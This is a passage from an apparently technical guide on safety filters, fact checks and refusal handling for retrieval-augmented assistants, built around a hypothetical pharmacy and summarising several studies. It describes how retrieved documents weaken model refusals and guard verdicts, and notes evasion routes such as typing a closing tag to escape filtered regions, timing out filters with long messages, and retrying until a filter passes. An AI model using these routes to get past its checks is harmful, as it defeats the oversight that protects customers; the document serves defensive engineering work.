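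AWS also sells a check that uses formal logic to test whether an answer is consistent with a policy the customer describes. AWS suggests using it for personnel policies, product information and operating procedures. The pharmacy could write its dose limits as rules, such as "if the customer is an adult with kidney disease, the daily number of tablets must not exceed three." Logic handles such combinations of conditions well, but it can't check an answer to a question the policy doesn't cover. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy. Customers can save test questions and rerun them after each change to the rules, and they can combine these checks with the ordinary grounding check.

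### When the source is wrong

As in the example of the outdated leaflet, a check that uses only the supplied text will pass an answer that repeats the text's mistake. AWS describes its grounding score as a test of whether an answer is "factually accurate based on the source", and the last four words are easy to overlook. If the pharmacy still has the old leaflet, an answer of eight tablets matches it almost word for word and gets a very high score. The correct answer, six, contradicts the leaflet and fails. Raising the threshold can't help, because the wrong answer scores higher. A check against formal rules fails in the same way if someone has copied the old limit into the policy.

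This isn't a rare or artificial problem. The assessors of the Korean financial assistant had outdated reference documents among their categories of error.

If the search returns both leaflets, the checker may detect the conflict. Under Yu and colleagues' rule that a contradiction outranks support, the first pass would flag the answer whether it gave six or eight, since each figure contradicts one of the leaflets. A pharmacist who looked into the flag would then find both documents.

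Otherwise the check needs evidence from outside the pharmacy's files. A web search can supply it, but there is less proof that this works than there is for checking against a given text. GauntletScore normally searches the web and gives some sources more weight than others, but Hobbs and Hinson switched this off for their test. OpenAI's grading model looked claims up on the web, but people often disagreed with its verdicts. An open search could also return a forum post or another pharmacy's copy of the old leaflet. For doses, it would be safer to search only the manufacturer's site and compare the date of the leaflet there with the date of the pharmacy's copy.

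## How retrieval changes the safety of the model and its filters

Retrieval gives the model better facts, but it also changes the prompt, which can change how the model and its filters treat a harmful request. Suppose the pharmacy tests its model and its guard model on harmful requests without any leaflets. Both may do well, but neither test covers the live service, where the model receives each request with several passages attached and the guard may receive them too.

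### Safe models with safe passages

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. For retrieval, they used a keyword search to pick five passages per question from about 20 million in English Wikipedia, and instructed the model to answer only from those. Without retrieval, the model had to use its own knowledge. The guard model Llama Guard 2 classified each answer as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched those of another judging model 85% of the time.

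Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Eight of the eleven models changed markedly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed. The table shows six of them. Figures preceded by "about" are calculated from the other published numbers.

| Model | Unsafe answers without passages | Unsafe answers with passages | When all five passages were safe | When at least one was unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
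| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | about 1% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | about 8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | about 3% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | about 13% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | about 37% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Wikipedia contains some dangerous material, but too little to explain the rise in unsafe answers. An and colleagues checked the passages with two models, then reviewed the flagged ones by hand. Only 5.3% of the sets of five passages included a harmful answer to the question, mostly in articles about famous malware. These sets were much more dangerous than the others. Of 1,000 harmful questions, about 53 would come with an unsafe passage, and Llama-3-8B would answer 17 of those unsafely, along with 75 of the other 947. That is why 81.8% of its unsafe answers came with safe passages.

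An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use. When asked how to escape the police in a car chase, Llama-3-8B turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice for the driver. The model also added knowledge from its training, against the prompt's instructions. Most of the advice in the car chase answer appeared nowhere in the passages, and the same model had refused the request without them.

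An and colleagues suspect that the change of task is the cause. Safety training mostly uses bare questions, but when a prompt includes passages the model has to summarise sources, and it may not refuse as it was trained to. Once it starts to answer, it uses whatever it learned in training. They didn't test this explanation directly, but they found that a single passage was enough to change a model's behaviour and that unsafe answers tended to increase with more passages. Retrieving fewer passages (a smaller *k*) would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

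Gemma-7B looks unaffected, but it gave few harmful answers partly because it was poor at using passages at all. On harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, it was right only 42.5% of the time and declined to answer 22.2% of the time. The pharmacy should therefore check how a model handles ordinary questions about leaflets before treating a low rate of harmful answers as good news.

All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, and the rates for current models could be very different. The study's 16 categories of harm include unauthorised medical advice, so the study treats some answers a pharmacy would want to give as unsafe.

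### What the documents have to contain

Because An and colleagues used a real search engine, they couldn't control what each question retrieved. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) supplied the documents themselves. They wrote questions with the help of a language model, starting from Wikipedia articles that contain potentially harmful details. They then tested five open models on 346 of these questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random documents on harmless subjects such as birds and gardens.

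The table shows how often each model's answer contained the specific harmful information:

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | On-topic documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

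Three guard models also classified each answer as harmful or not, and an answer counted as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The rates of unsafe answers by this measure were lower than the ones above but followed a similar pattern.

The results confirm that a model that is safe without documents isn't necessarily safe with them. When a document contained the answer, the two models that already gave it about 26% of the time became roughly three times more likely to do so, and the others became several times more likely. An and colleagues had predicted that the safest model without retrieval would also be the safest with it, and Phi-4 was the safest in both cases. But Qwen went from third safest without documents to least safe when it had the answer or on-topic documents.

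The results for on-topic documents only partly support the earlier study. The guard models rated Gemma, Llama and Ministral about as safe with these documents as with none, or safer. They rated Phi slightly less safe and Qwen clearly less safe. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical agent when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it noted that they didn't contain the information, then gave instructions anyway. An and colleagues described this failure, but most models in the newer test rarely showed it.

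The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. An and colleagues included requests to write something, such as a misleading political speech, and almost any article on the subject can help with that. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out such requests and asked for particular facts, which an article on the subject may not supply.

All five models behaved most safely when given random documents, so a long prompt alone doesn't seem to weaken a model's safeguards. But part of this safety came from models declining because they couldn't find the answer in the documents. Without documents, for example, Phi-4 refused on ethical grounds to answer a question about causing fatal car accidents. With documents about gardening, it replied that they didn't mention the subject. Both replies are harmless, but only the ethical refusal suggests what the model would do if the documents did contain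 the answer. If the pharmacy tests its assistant with requests that its leaflets don't cover, it may be measuring gaps in the leaflets rather than the assistant's safeguards.

#### How far the judges agreed

A safety rate also depends on which guard model judges the responses. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured agreement between each pair of guard models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two.

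The judges disagree partly because they cover different subjects. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud, while Llama Guard flagged 14.8% and WildGuard 16.2%. Llama Guard flagged the fewest answers about drugs (15.0%, against 22.8% for ShieldGemma and 24.4% for WildGuard) and about suicide (11.8%, against 22.5% and 18.0%). Drugs and suicide are the subjects that matter most to a pharmacy, so testing its assistant with Llama Guard alone could make the assistant look safer than it is. The broad pattern across the four conditions was similar for every judge, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single rate.

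Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran each question only once. They tested no commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms, and the largest model they did test had 14 billion parameters. Their results therefore can't establish how the newest commercial models behave when given documents.

### Pages that warn against the request

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tests whether a web page that warns against something makes a model more cautious. The study used 320 harmful requests and 1,405 real web pages, ranging from those that discourage the act to those that explain it. A language model scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full help with the request).

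Eight open models scored 1.80 on average without a page, 1.72 with an irrelevant page, 2.25 with one that opposed the request, and 2.91 with one that directly helped. One model refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after receiving a page of emergency advice for fire wardens. The page contained no such threat, so it must have come from the model's own knowledge. In two models, hiding the topic words in such pages restored the refusals, which suggests that the subject of the page triggers the effect.

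This result largely agrees with the mixed results for on-topic documents in RAG-Safety-Bench once the models are considered separately. Four of the eight models in Nawal and colleagues' test were Qwen models, and their scores rose by an average of 0.70 with opposing pages. The other four models' scores rose by an average of 0.20, and Gemma's didn't rise at all. Among the closed models, the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose by less than 0.1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by 0.61. A company has to test the model it plans to use with retrieved documents, because neither the model's size nor its results without documents will predict the outcome.

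The score also depends on how the page reaches the model. It averaged 2.66 when the model fetched the page itself in response to the harmful request, 2.47 when the software pasted the same text into the prompt, and 2.44 when the model had fetched the page in a turn before the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues think a model becomes less likely to refuse a request once it has acted on it. This part of the risk applies to assistants that decide for themselves when to search. The pharmacy's assistant avoids it because the pharmacy's software fetches the leaflets.

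Shortening the text has a limited effect. Replacing each page with a 400-word summary removed about a third of the increase in six models. Selecting the five chunks most relevant to the request made almost no difference, presumably because those chunks are the parts of the page closest to the harmful subject.

#### Adding safety instructions

The easiest remedy is to remind the model in the prompt to consider safety. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models. Averaged over the models and two sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate was 90% without retrieval and 71% when the model could search Wikipedia. Instructions to check for ethical problems before searching and again before answering raised it to 79%. With the instructions, however, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on one set fell from 85% to 76%. The instructions are easy to add, so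 the pharmacy may as well include them, but it can't rely on them to undo the effect of retrieval.

### Guard models change their verdicts too

Many filters are language models themselves, so added text can affect them as well. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured this with the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which a guard's verdict changes when someone adds retrieved documents to the request:

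flip rate = cases with a different verdict / all cases

To test input filters, they compared the guard's verdicts on the request alone and on the request with five Wikipedia passages added. To test output filters, which see both the request and the answer, they added the passages only to the request and left the answer unchanged. The passages did not change how harmful the request or the answer was, so a perfectly steady guard would have a flip rate of zero.

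A company can easily measure the flip rate on its own traffic because no one has to label the requests. But the flip rate doesn't show whether the changes were improvements, and a guard that calls everything safe would have a flip rate of zero.

She et al. tested five guards on 6,795 harmful queries and about 54,000 answers from eight models. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, instructed to act as guards.

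| Position of the guard | Average flip rate on harmful queries | Range across guards | Changes for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 10.9% | 3–24% | 72% |
| Output filter | 8.4% | 5–15% | 64% |

Because the answers had no safety labels, the 64% comes from only 150 changed verdicts that the team checked by hand. For input filters the labels were known, and the flip rate can be converted into lost recall. If *F* is the flip rate on harmful requests and *n* the share of changes for the worse, the guard newly misses *nF* of the requests and newly catches (1 − *n*)*F*:

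loss of recall = *nF* − (1 − *n*)*F* = *F*(2*n* − 1)

About 24% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts changed, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse, so its recall fell by about 19 percentage points (0.24 × (0.9 − 0.1)). Across the five guards, recall fell by an average of about seven points.

On 1,569 safe queries that resemble harmful ones, the input filters changed about 14% of their verdicts. Most of the changes corrected false alarms, and a third were for the worse. She et al. suggest that harmless encyclopaedia text pushes a filter towards "safe", whatever the request. That has much the same effect as raising the filter's threshold, so a company whose filter outputs a score could try lowering the threshold to compensate. This would fix only part of the problem, because the filters made mistakes in both directions. Output filters didn't show the same benefit. In a small sample of 50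 changed verdicts on answers to safe queries, 62% were for the worse.

One passage changed many verdicts, and adding more passages changed few others. The relevance of the passages mattered little for the guards, unlike for the served models. Random passages changed fewer verdicts than relevant ones in some guards and more in others, including Llama Guard 4 as an input filter. A different search method reduced the flip rate for most guards, but a substantial number of verdicts still changed.

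A guard's steadiness also depended on whether it filtered inputs or outputs. gpt-oss-20b was the second steadiest input filter and the least steady output filter. Llama Guard 4 was the least steady input filter but the steadiest of the three Llama Guards as an output filter. The pharmacy can't assume that a guard that is steady in one position will be steady in the other.

Setting gpt-oss-120b to reason longer reduced its flip rate only slightly, by about 0.5 percentage points as an input filter and 1.5 as an output filter. At the same setting, gpt-oss-20b ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. She and colleagues also added an instruction to the filters' prompts to ignore any retrieved documents. This lowered the flip rate for all five output filters but for only three of the five input filters. For four of the input filters, a larger share of the remaining flips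 were for the worse.

### What text to give each filter

When retrieval weakens both the filter and the model, the losses multiply. Suppose an input filter catches 90% of harmful requests when tested on bare requests, and a model answers 0.3% of harmful requests unsafely when tested without documents. From these separate tests, an engineer would expect 100 of 1,000 harmful requests to pass the filter and lead to 0.3 unsafe answers. Now suppose the filter also receives the retrieved passages and loses seven points of recall, so 170 requests get through, and the model answers 9.2% of them unsafely, the rate for Llama-3-8B with passages. The result is about 16 unsafe answers, some 50 times as many as the engineer expected. These figures come from different experiments with old models, and requests that pass a filter may be harder or easier than average for the model to refuse. But an engineer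 who multiplies the results of separate tests can still be wrong by a large factor.

The pharmacy can avoid the filter's part of this loss by giving its input filter only the customer's words. Nawal and colleagues compared the choices with Llama Guard 3, and the table shows how often it flagged each kind of case:

| Case | Request alone | Request and page together |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with a page on the subject | 97.1% | 86.1% |
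| Request to summarise the same page | 0% | 35.0% |
| Harmless question with a harmless page | 0% | 0% |

Adding the page made the guard worse at catching openly harmful requests. But a guard that receives only the request can't catch someone who supplies a page of dangerous instructions and asks for a summary, because the request itself is harmless. A guard that also received the page flagged 42.2% of such requests when the page directly helped with the harmful act. The 35.0% in the table is lower because it also includes pages that warn against the act. The harmful requests in this test were blatant, so a filter would probably catch fewer than 97% of disguised ones.

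The importance of each of these weaknesses depends on who supplies the documents. The pharmacy's customers can't add leaflets, so its input filter should check the request alone, before retrieval starts. A product that accepts links or uploaded files needs that check and then a second one that covers the documents. In either case, the filter needs enough of the conversation to classify a short message correctly. For example, "And how many for someone who weighs 60 kilos?" could follow a question about the normal dose or one about poisoning a relative.

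Output filters need the request and the answer but usually not the retrieved passages, which make their verdicts less consistent. An answer can give a customer the means to poison someone whether or not a leaflet supports it. The fact check does need the passages. Leaving them out of the filter's input creates one gap, because an answer such as "yes, the amount in section 4 would be enough" is too vague to judge without section 4. The pharmacy can reduce this risk by instructing the model to write answers that make sense without the leaflet.

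In Nawal and colleagues' test, an output filter that received both the harmful request and the answer removed most of the harm that retrieval had added. The share of answers that gave at least partial help fell from 46.4% to 5.1% with retrieval, and from 24.6% to 3.6% without it. The filter's false positive rate was 21–25% with retrieval and 7–9% without. Every request in the test was harmful, so the false positives were mild answers to people with bad intentions. The pharmacy would have to measure the rate for ordinary customers separately.

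A provider that uses a probe can't make this choice so easily, because the served model's activations reflect everything in the prompt. The provider has to test the probe on prompts that contain documents, and probably train it on them too.

#### Default settings on Amazon and Microsoft

An engineer may give a filter the whole prompt by accident. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, Bedrock Guardrails checks the complete prompt unless the software puts tags around the parts to check, in which case it ignores everything outside them. AWS gives retrieval as an example of when to use tags, because the company already trusts its own documents. The software should put a new random string in the tag for each request. Otherwise, a user could type the closing tag and write the rest of the message outside the checked part. These tags work with only some of AWS's API calls,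 and its Converse API has a separate setting for the same purpose.

If Amazon also handles the retrieval, guardrails apply to the input and the answer but not to the retrieved passages, according to AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data*. A company therefore can't count on the guardrails to catch a dangerous document in its own collection.

On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft checks the latest user message for harms such as violence and self-harm. If software pastes leaflets into that message without marking them as documents, the filter may check them along with the user's own words. Microsoft also offers an optional check of marked documents for planted instructions, which are commands that someone has hidden in a document for the model to follow. Marking the leaflets correctly does not guarantee that Microsoft also checks them for harmful content.

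### Screening documents before indexing

Since the filters on either side of the model may never check the retrieved passages, the company can screen its documents when it builds the index. The benefit depends on what the collection contains. In An and colleagues' test, perfect screening would have lowered Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to about 7.9%, because few questions had an unsafe passage among their search results. This estimate assumes that, once those passages were removed, the model would have answered these questions unsafely as often as it did the others. In RAG-Safety-Bench, where a document always contained the answer, 41.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers included the harmful information. That share fell to 4.3% when the document was replaced with on-topic ones.

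The pharmacy is closer to the second case. Its leaflets have overdose sections, so a customer who asks how much Veltadol would kill someone may retrieve the passage that answers the question. The pharmacy can't just delete these sections, because a parent whose child has swallowed tablets needs the advice about symptoms and emergency help. It could split each section, leaving that advice in the customers' index and moving the toxic amounts to an index that only its pharmacists can search. A general guard model wouldn't make this distinction without the pharmacy's policy, and a pharmacist should check the result.

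Screening documents with a guard model is unreliable, because the model misses harmful documents and flags harmless ones. When Nawal and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 classify 1,498 web pages on their own, it flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly helped with a harmful request and 18.8% of those that warned against one. In another experiment with fewer pages, the figures were 54% and 37%. An and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 raised many false alarms on documents because it had been trained mostly on models' answers. They required a second model to agree before marking a document as unsafe, then corrected the remaining false alarms by hand.

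Manual review is much more practical for a few hundred leaflets than for live traffic, because each leaflet needs review only when it is new or has changed. AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock* describes a suitable arrangement for personal data, in which one tool removes personal details from each document and a second tool scans the result. Documents with serious findings go to a quarantine folder, and only the rest enter the index. The pharmacy could use the same steps for harmful content and have a pharmacist review the quarantined leaflets.

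Careful screening can't remove the effect of ordinary on-topic documents, because nothing in them is wrong. A leaflet that correctly explains how to take Veltadol may still make some models more willing to answer a harmful question about the drug. A product that searches the open web also can't screen pages in advance, so it has to check them after each search or restrict the search to sites it has already reviewed.

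## Deciding what happens when a check fails

A filter or fact check produces only a flag or a score. The pharmacy's software has to turn that into a message the customer can read, and the right message depends on what the check found.

### Harmful content and doubtful facts

If the output filter flags an answer that explains how much Veltadol would kill an adult, the software should withhold the whole answer. A warning label wouldn't stop a poisoner from using it, and correcting its figures would make it more dangerous. If the software deleted only one sentence, the rest might still help the poisoner. The software should give only a brief reason for withholding the answer, because a detailed one would show an attacker which words to change.

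An unsupported claim usually appears in the answer to an honest question. Most of the answer is probably right, so withholding all of it would keep useful information from the customer. A detailed explanation also helps, because she can check the leaflet herself.

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse with a fixed message | Clearly harmful requests or answers | Useless to a customer blocked by mistake |
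| Offer a safe alternative, such as an emergency number | Requests that may come from someone in danger | Someone has to write it in advance for each subject |
| Remove the unsupported sentence | Side remarks that the rest doesn't depend on | Can delete a correct warning |
| Mark the sentence as unconfirmed | Low stakes, or expert readers | Readers may ignore the mark |
| Generate a new answer | Answers with several unsupported claims | May repeat the error |
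| Rewrite the claim using the checker's explanation | Claims that the source contradicts | Can spoil correct claims |
| Say that no answer was found | Questions the documents don't cover | Loses answers the model had right |
| Pass to a person | High stakes, or sources that conflict | Slow, and needs staff |
| Pass to another model | Harmless requests that a provider's filter blocked | Gives a harmful request another chance |

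In a tutorial by the chip maker NVIDIA, a chatbot answers a request for help planning a theft with "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." That reply is adequate for a thief, but when harmful requests are rare, most of the people a filter blocks may have done nothing wrong. One of them could be a parent whose child has swallowed tablets, so the pharmacy's message should include an emergency number and a way to reach a pharmacist. The same message would also be useful to a customer who is thinking of suicide.

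Deleting a claim that fails the fact check can make an answer more dangerous. Suppose the check wrongly rejects "Adults with kidney disease should take no more than three tablets." Without that sentence, the answer gives six tablets as the only limit, even though everything left in it matches the leaflet. The software should never delete a restriction on its own. If a claim about a dose fails, the software can rewrite it from the leaflet or hold the answer for a pharmacist. If a fresh search contradicts the leaflet, rewriting from the leaflet would restore the error, so the question has to go to the pharmacist.

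When the pharmacy decides to mark a claim, its software should add the mark rather than the model. For example, the link-checking program of Han and colleagues puts its warning at the top of the answer. A model can't do this reliably because it writes the top of the answer before the links. In a small test, the program found every link and judged 83% of them correctly, compared with 54% for the best of five older models.

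### What rewriting fixes and what it breaks

Rewriting is attractive because the customer gets a complete, corrected answer. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers, 100 contain a hallucination, meaning a claim that the leaflets don't support. The detector finds 80 of them, and the repair step fixes 80% of those, close to the 80.7% that Han and colleagues report for theirs. This repairs 64 answers and leaves 36 bad ones, 20 that the detector missed and 16 that the repair didn't fix.

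The detector also flags some sound answers. With a false positive rate of 5%, it sends 45 of the 900 sound answers to the rewriter, so more than a third of the 125 answers that go there had nothing wrong with them. Let *b* be the share of answers that are bad, *r* the detector's recall, *s* the share of detected errors that the repair fixes, *f* the false positive rate and *d* the share of sound answers that rewriting spoils. Then, for *N* answers:

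bad answers after repair = *N* × [*b*(1 − *rs*) + (1 − *b*)*fd*]

The table shows the result for three values of *d*. The 29% in the bottom row is the false positive rate of the language model that judged whole answers in the TRIVIA+ test.

| False positive rate | Sound answers rewritten | Bad answers left if *d* = 2% | If *d* = 10% | If *d* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 37 | 41 | 50 |
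| 29% | 261 | 41 | 62 | 114 |

In the last cell, the pharmacy ends up with more bad answers than the 100 it started with. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in models that revise their own answers. When most answers start out right, spoiling a small share of them can cancel the gain from fixing a much larger share of the wrong ones. If the pharmacy had no detector and rewrote all 1,000 answers, fixing 80% of the 100 bad ones would gain 80 good answers, but spoiling 9% of the 900 sound ones would lose 81.

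#### Measurements from 2026

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares three kinds of repair on the 916 answers its detector had flagged. A language model checked each claim against the source, and the software then deleted the rejected claims, replaced them with text from the source, or had another model rewrite them. If a replacement failed a further check, the software used a simpler repair. Three language models, including Qwen, which had checked the claims, then judged whether each answer still contained a hallucination. Some figures below are calculated from published differences.

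| Repair | Claims kept | Still hallucinated, according to Qwen | According to Llama | According to Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

The judges rank the methods in the same order, with deletion leaving the fewest hallucinations and losing the most content. Their absolute rates are less reliable. People had found hallucinations in only 81% of the original answers, so all three judges were too strict, and Gemma flagged almost everything. Even by Qwen's verdicts, rewriting fixed less than a third of the bad answers, far short of the 80% assumed above. These were long answers, often with several errors, and one remaining error was enough to fail an answer. With *s* at 30%, the worked example would end with 76 bad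 answers instead of 36, not counting any good answers that rewriting spoils.

The repair step also edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that people had labelled clean. Much of what the repair step deleted or changed was probably sound, because only 40% of the claims that the checker rejected overlapped with errors that people had marked. An edit doesn't always make an answer worse, and nobody measured how useful the edited answers were. But in one case the software replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about its menu, and the replacement counted as content kept.

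In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model checked each claim against the guidelines, and the pipeline rewrote the rejected claims and checked them again. People judged the corrections. Across all runs, the first check rejected 606 claims, of which 284 were real hallucinations. Most of the others were the checker's mistakes.

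Correction removed most of the errors that the checker had found, but the checker still rejected 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were real errors. The correction step had introduced 17 of those errors, about a third.

Neither study measured *d* directly. The closest figures come from *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), which tests language models on correcting speech transcripts. When a model corrected its own drafts without the recording, it introduced errors into 13–32% of the error-free drafts, in one case changing "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the recording, it did so in only 1–3%. For drafts from a different system, the rates were 4–18% without the recording and 3–7% with it. Transcribing speech is a different task from answering questions, but a rewriter without the leaflet likewise lacks the source it needs to check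 its changes.

The pharmacy should therefore give the rewriter the leaflet passage, the failed claim and the checker's explanation, such as "the leaflet requires four hours between doses, not two". It should let the rewriter change only that claim. Han and colleagues' repair model also receives the detector's explanation. Before accepting the result, the software can test for numbers, dates and names that don't appear in the source and repeat the fact check. A test like this rejected 773 of the 1,686 rewrites proposed in the comparison of three repairs. The safety filter also has to run again, because it hasn't checked the new wording.

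### How many attempts to allow

If the rewritten answer fails as well, the software could keep trying until one passes. But each attempt is also another chance for a bad answer to get past the checker. Suppose the model can't answer a question correctly and the checker misses 20% of bad answers. If its errors are independent, the chance that a bad answer gets through within *n* attempts is:

*P* = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

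If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one passes is 49% for three attempts and 67% for five. The real figures are probably lower, because a checker that rejects one version will tend to reject a similar one.

In Masimov and colleagues' test, 85–95% of the correction loops ended with the checker accepting every claim. But a single run found only 36–41% of the true hallucinations, while three runs together found 71–80%, so the checker's acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was correct. One rewrite is a reasonable limit for the pharmacy. If the rewritten answer also fails the check, the software can show the leaflet passage or refer the customer to a pharmacist.

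The retry limit should be zero for an answer that the safety filter has flagged, because regenerating it would give an attacker several chances to get past the filter with one request.

### How an API reports a blocked answer

The provider's own filters can also block a request or stop an answer, and the pharmacy's software has to detect when they do. Every reply from a web service carries a status code, where 200 means success and 400 means the service rejected the request. Providers use these codes differently. The table draws on Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* and the documentation of Google, Google Cloud and OpenAI.

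| API | Blocked request | Blocked or shortened answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Status 200, `stop_reason` is "refusal", no content | The same `stop_reason`, sometimes after partial text |
| Azure OpenAI | Status 400, error code "content_filter" | Status 200, `finish_reason` is "content_filter" |
| Gemini, Interactions API | Status 400, error code such as "safety" or "jailbreak" | Status 400, error code "safety"; an error event when streaming |
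| Gemini on Google Cloud | A `blockReason` in `promptFeedback` | `finishReason` is "SAFETY", content field cleared |
| OpenAI, Responses API | Not specified here | `incomplete_details.reason` is "content_filter" |

A program that ignores these fields may show a shortened answer that gives the limit of six tablets but stops before the exception for kidney disease. Anthropic therefore tells customers to discard partial text. On Google Cloud, the text of a blocked answer is empty, so such a program shows a blank reply.

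When a filter blocks an answer, a program that expects structured data may crash. The programmer veeceey (2026) reported that a filtered OpenAI answer arrived as a plain-sentence refusal where the code expected a list of steps and a result. Users may also see a raw technical error. JDA (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, described this happening at a forensic engineering firm, where Microsoft's violence filter blocked factual records of forklift accidents. One remedy is to handle every filtered answer in one place. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* documents a library option that turns any such answer into an error the program must handle, even if some text came back.

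The pharmacy's engineers can also miss refusals. A dashboard that counts only failed requests won't include refusals from Claude, because their status is 200. In a batch job, Anthropic marks a refused item as "succeeded". In its service for running agents, a refused turn can have the usual stop reason, "end_turn", so Anthropic tells customers to check a second field as well. When the model itself declines in ordinary words, no field marks the refusal. The pharmacy should count each kind of refusal separately, since a sudden rise may mean that a filter has started blocking harmless questions.

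Anthropic warns that after Claude refuses a message, it will keep refusing unless the software removes or rewords that message in the conversation. A customer who next asks about opening hours could get another refusal.

#### Trying another model

Sending a refused request to the same Claude model again usually produces another refusal, but a different model may answer. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so a less capable model may be allowed to answer a request that a stronger one can't. The Claude API can switch models automatically, and the customer either lets Anthropic choose the other model or names up to three. According to Anthropic, the switch happens automatically in its own apps, but API customers have to turn it on. They have to include the setting in every code path that sends a request, including the code that retries after an error.

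Switching to another model is useful when the provider's filter has blocked a harmless question. If the replacement model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so the pharmacy still needs a message for the customer. The pharmacy should not switch models for requests that its own filter has blocked, because they break its policy whichever model answers.

### When the check itself times out or crashes

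A check can also fail to produce a verdict. The software then has to either let the answer through, which engineers call failing open, or hold it back, which they call failing closed. Azure OpenAI fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft delivers the answer unfiltered and puts the error code "content_filter_error" among the filter results. In Microsoft's example, the status is 200 and the `finish_reason` is ordinary, so a program that checks only those two fields will treat the answer as having passed the filter.

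Suppose the pharmacy sends 10,000 answers a day, the fact check times out on one in 1,000, and 10% of answers contain a hallucination. Failing open lets through about one unchecked hallucination a day. Failing closed withholds that answer and nine sound ones. But timeouts tend to cluster, and a one-hour outage would affect more than 400 answers. If very long messages make the safety filter time out and it fails open, an attacker can also send such messages deliberately to get past it.

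The choice can differ by subject. An unchecked answer about delivery times does little harm, so the software can send it and check it later. If the safety filter returns no result on a question about drugs, the software should hold the answer and show the message with the emergency number. If only the fact check is down, it can show the leaflet passage word for word, since the passage contains no claims by the model. It must also show the passage's heading and date so the customer can notice if the search found the wrong one.

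### Text the customer has already read

With streaming, a flag may arrive after the customer has read the words it concerns. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two settings for Azure. By default, Azure collects a piece of the answer, checks it and then releases it. In the asynchronous setting, it releases the text at once and filters in parallel, so the warning can lag the harmful passage by up to about 1,000 characters. The application showing the answer then has to remove the text from the screen. Many of the pharmacy's answers are shorter than 1,000 characters, so a customer could see the whole answer before any warning. Amazon also checks each piece before release by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

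Checking an answer in pieces works less well for facts, because a later sentence can change what an earlier one means. *Token Streaming*, Salesforce's documentation for its chat service, says the service's check for hallucinations can't run until the answer is complete. If the answer fails, the service sends a signal with the reason "UNGROUNDED", followed by a new answer. The chat window can then replace the old text with the new answer.

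A check may fail after the customer has already seen the answer. If she has read that two hours between doses is enough and closed the page, she won't see a silent replacement, and if she is still there, she may not notice that one number has changed. The pharmacy should display a visible correction, such as "An earlier version of this answer gave two hours. The leaflet requires four." It should remove harmful content without repeating any of it. In both cases, the software also has to delete the failed answer from the conversation history, or the model may use it in its next reply. For answers about doses, it is safer to show nothing until the checks have finished.

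## Keeping the added delay small

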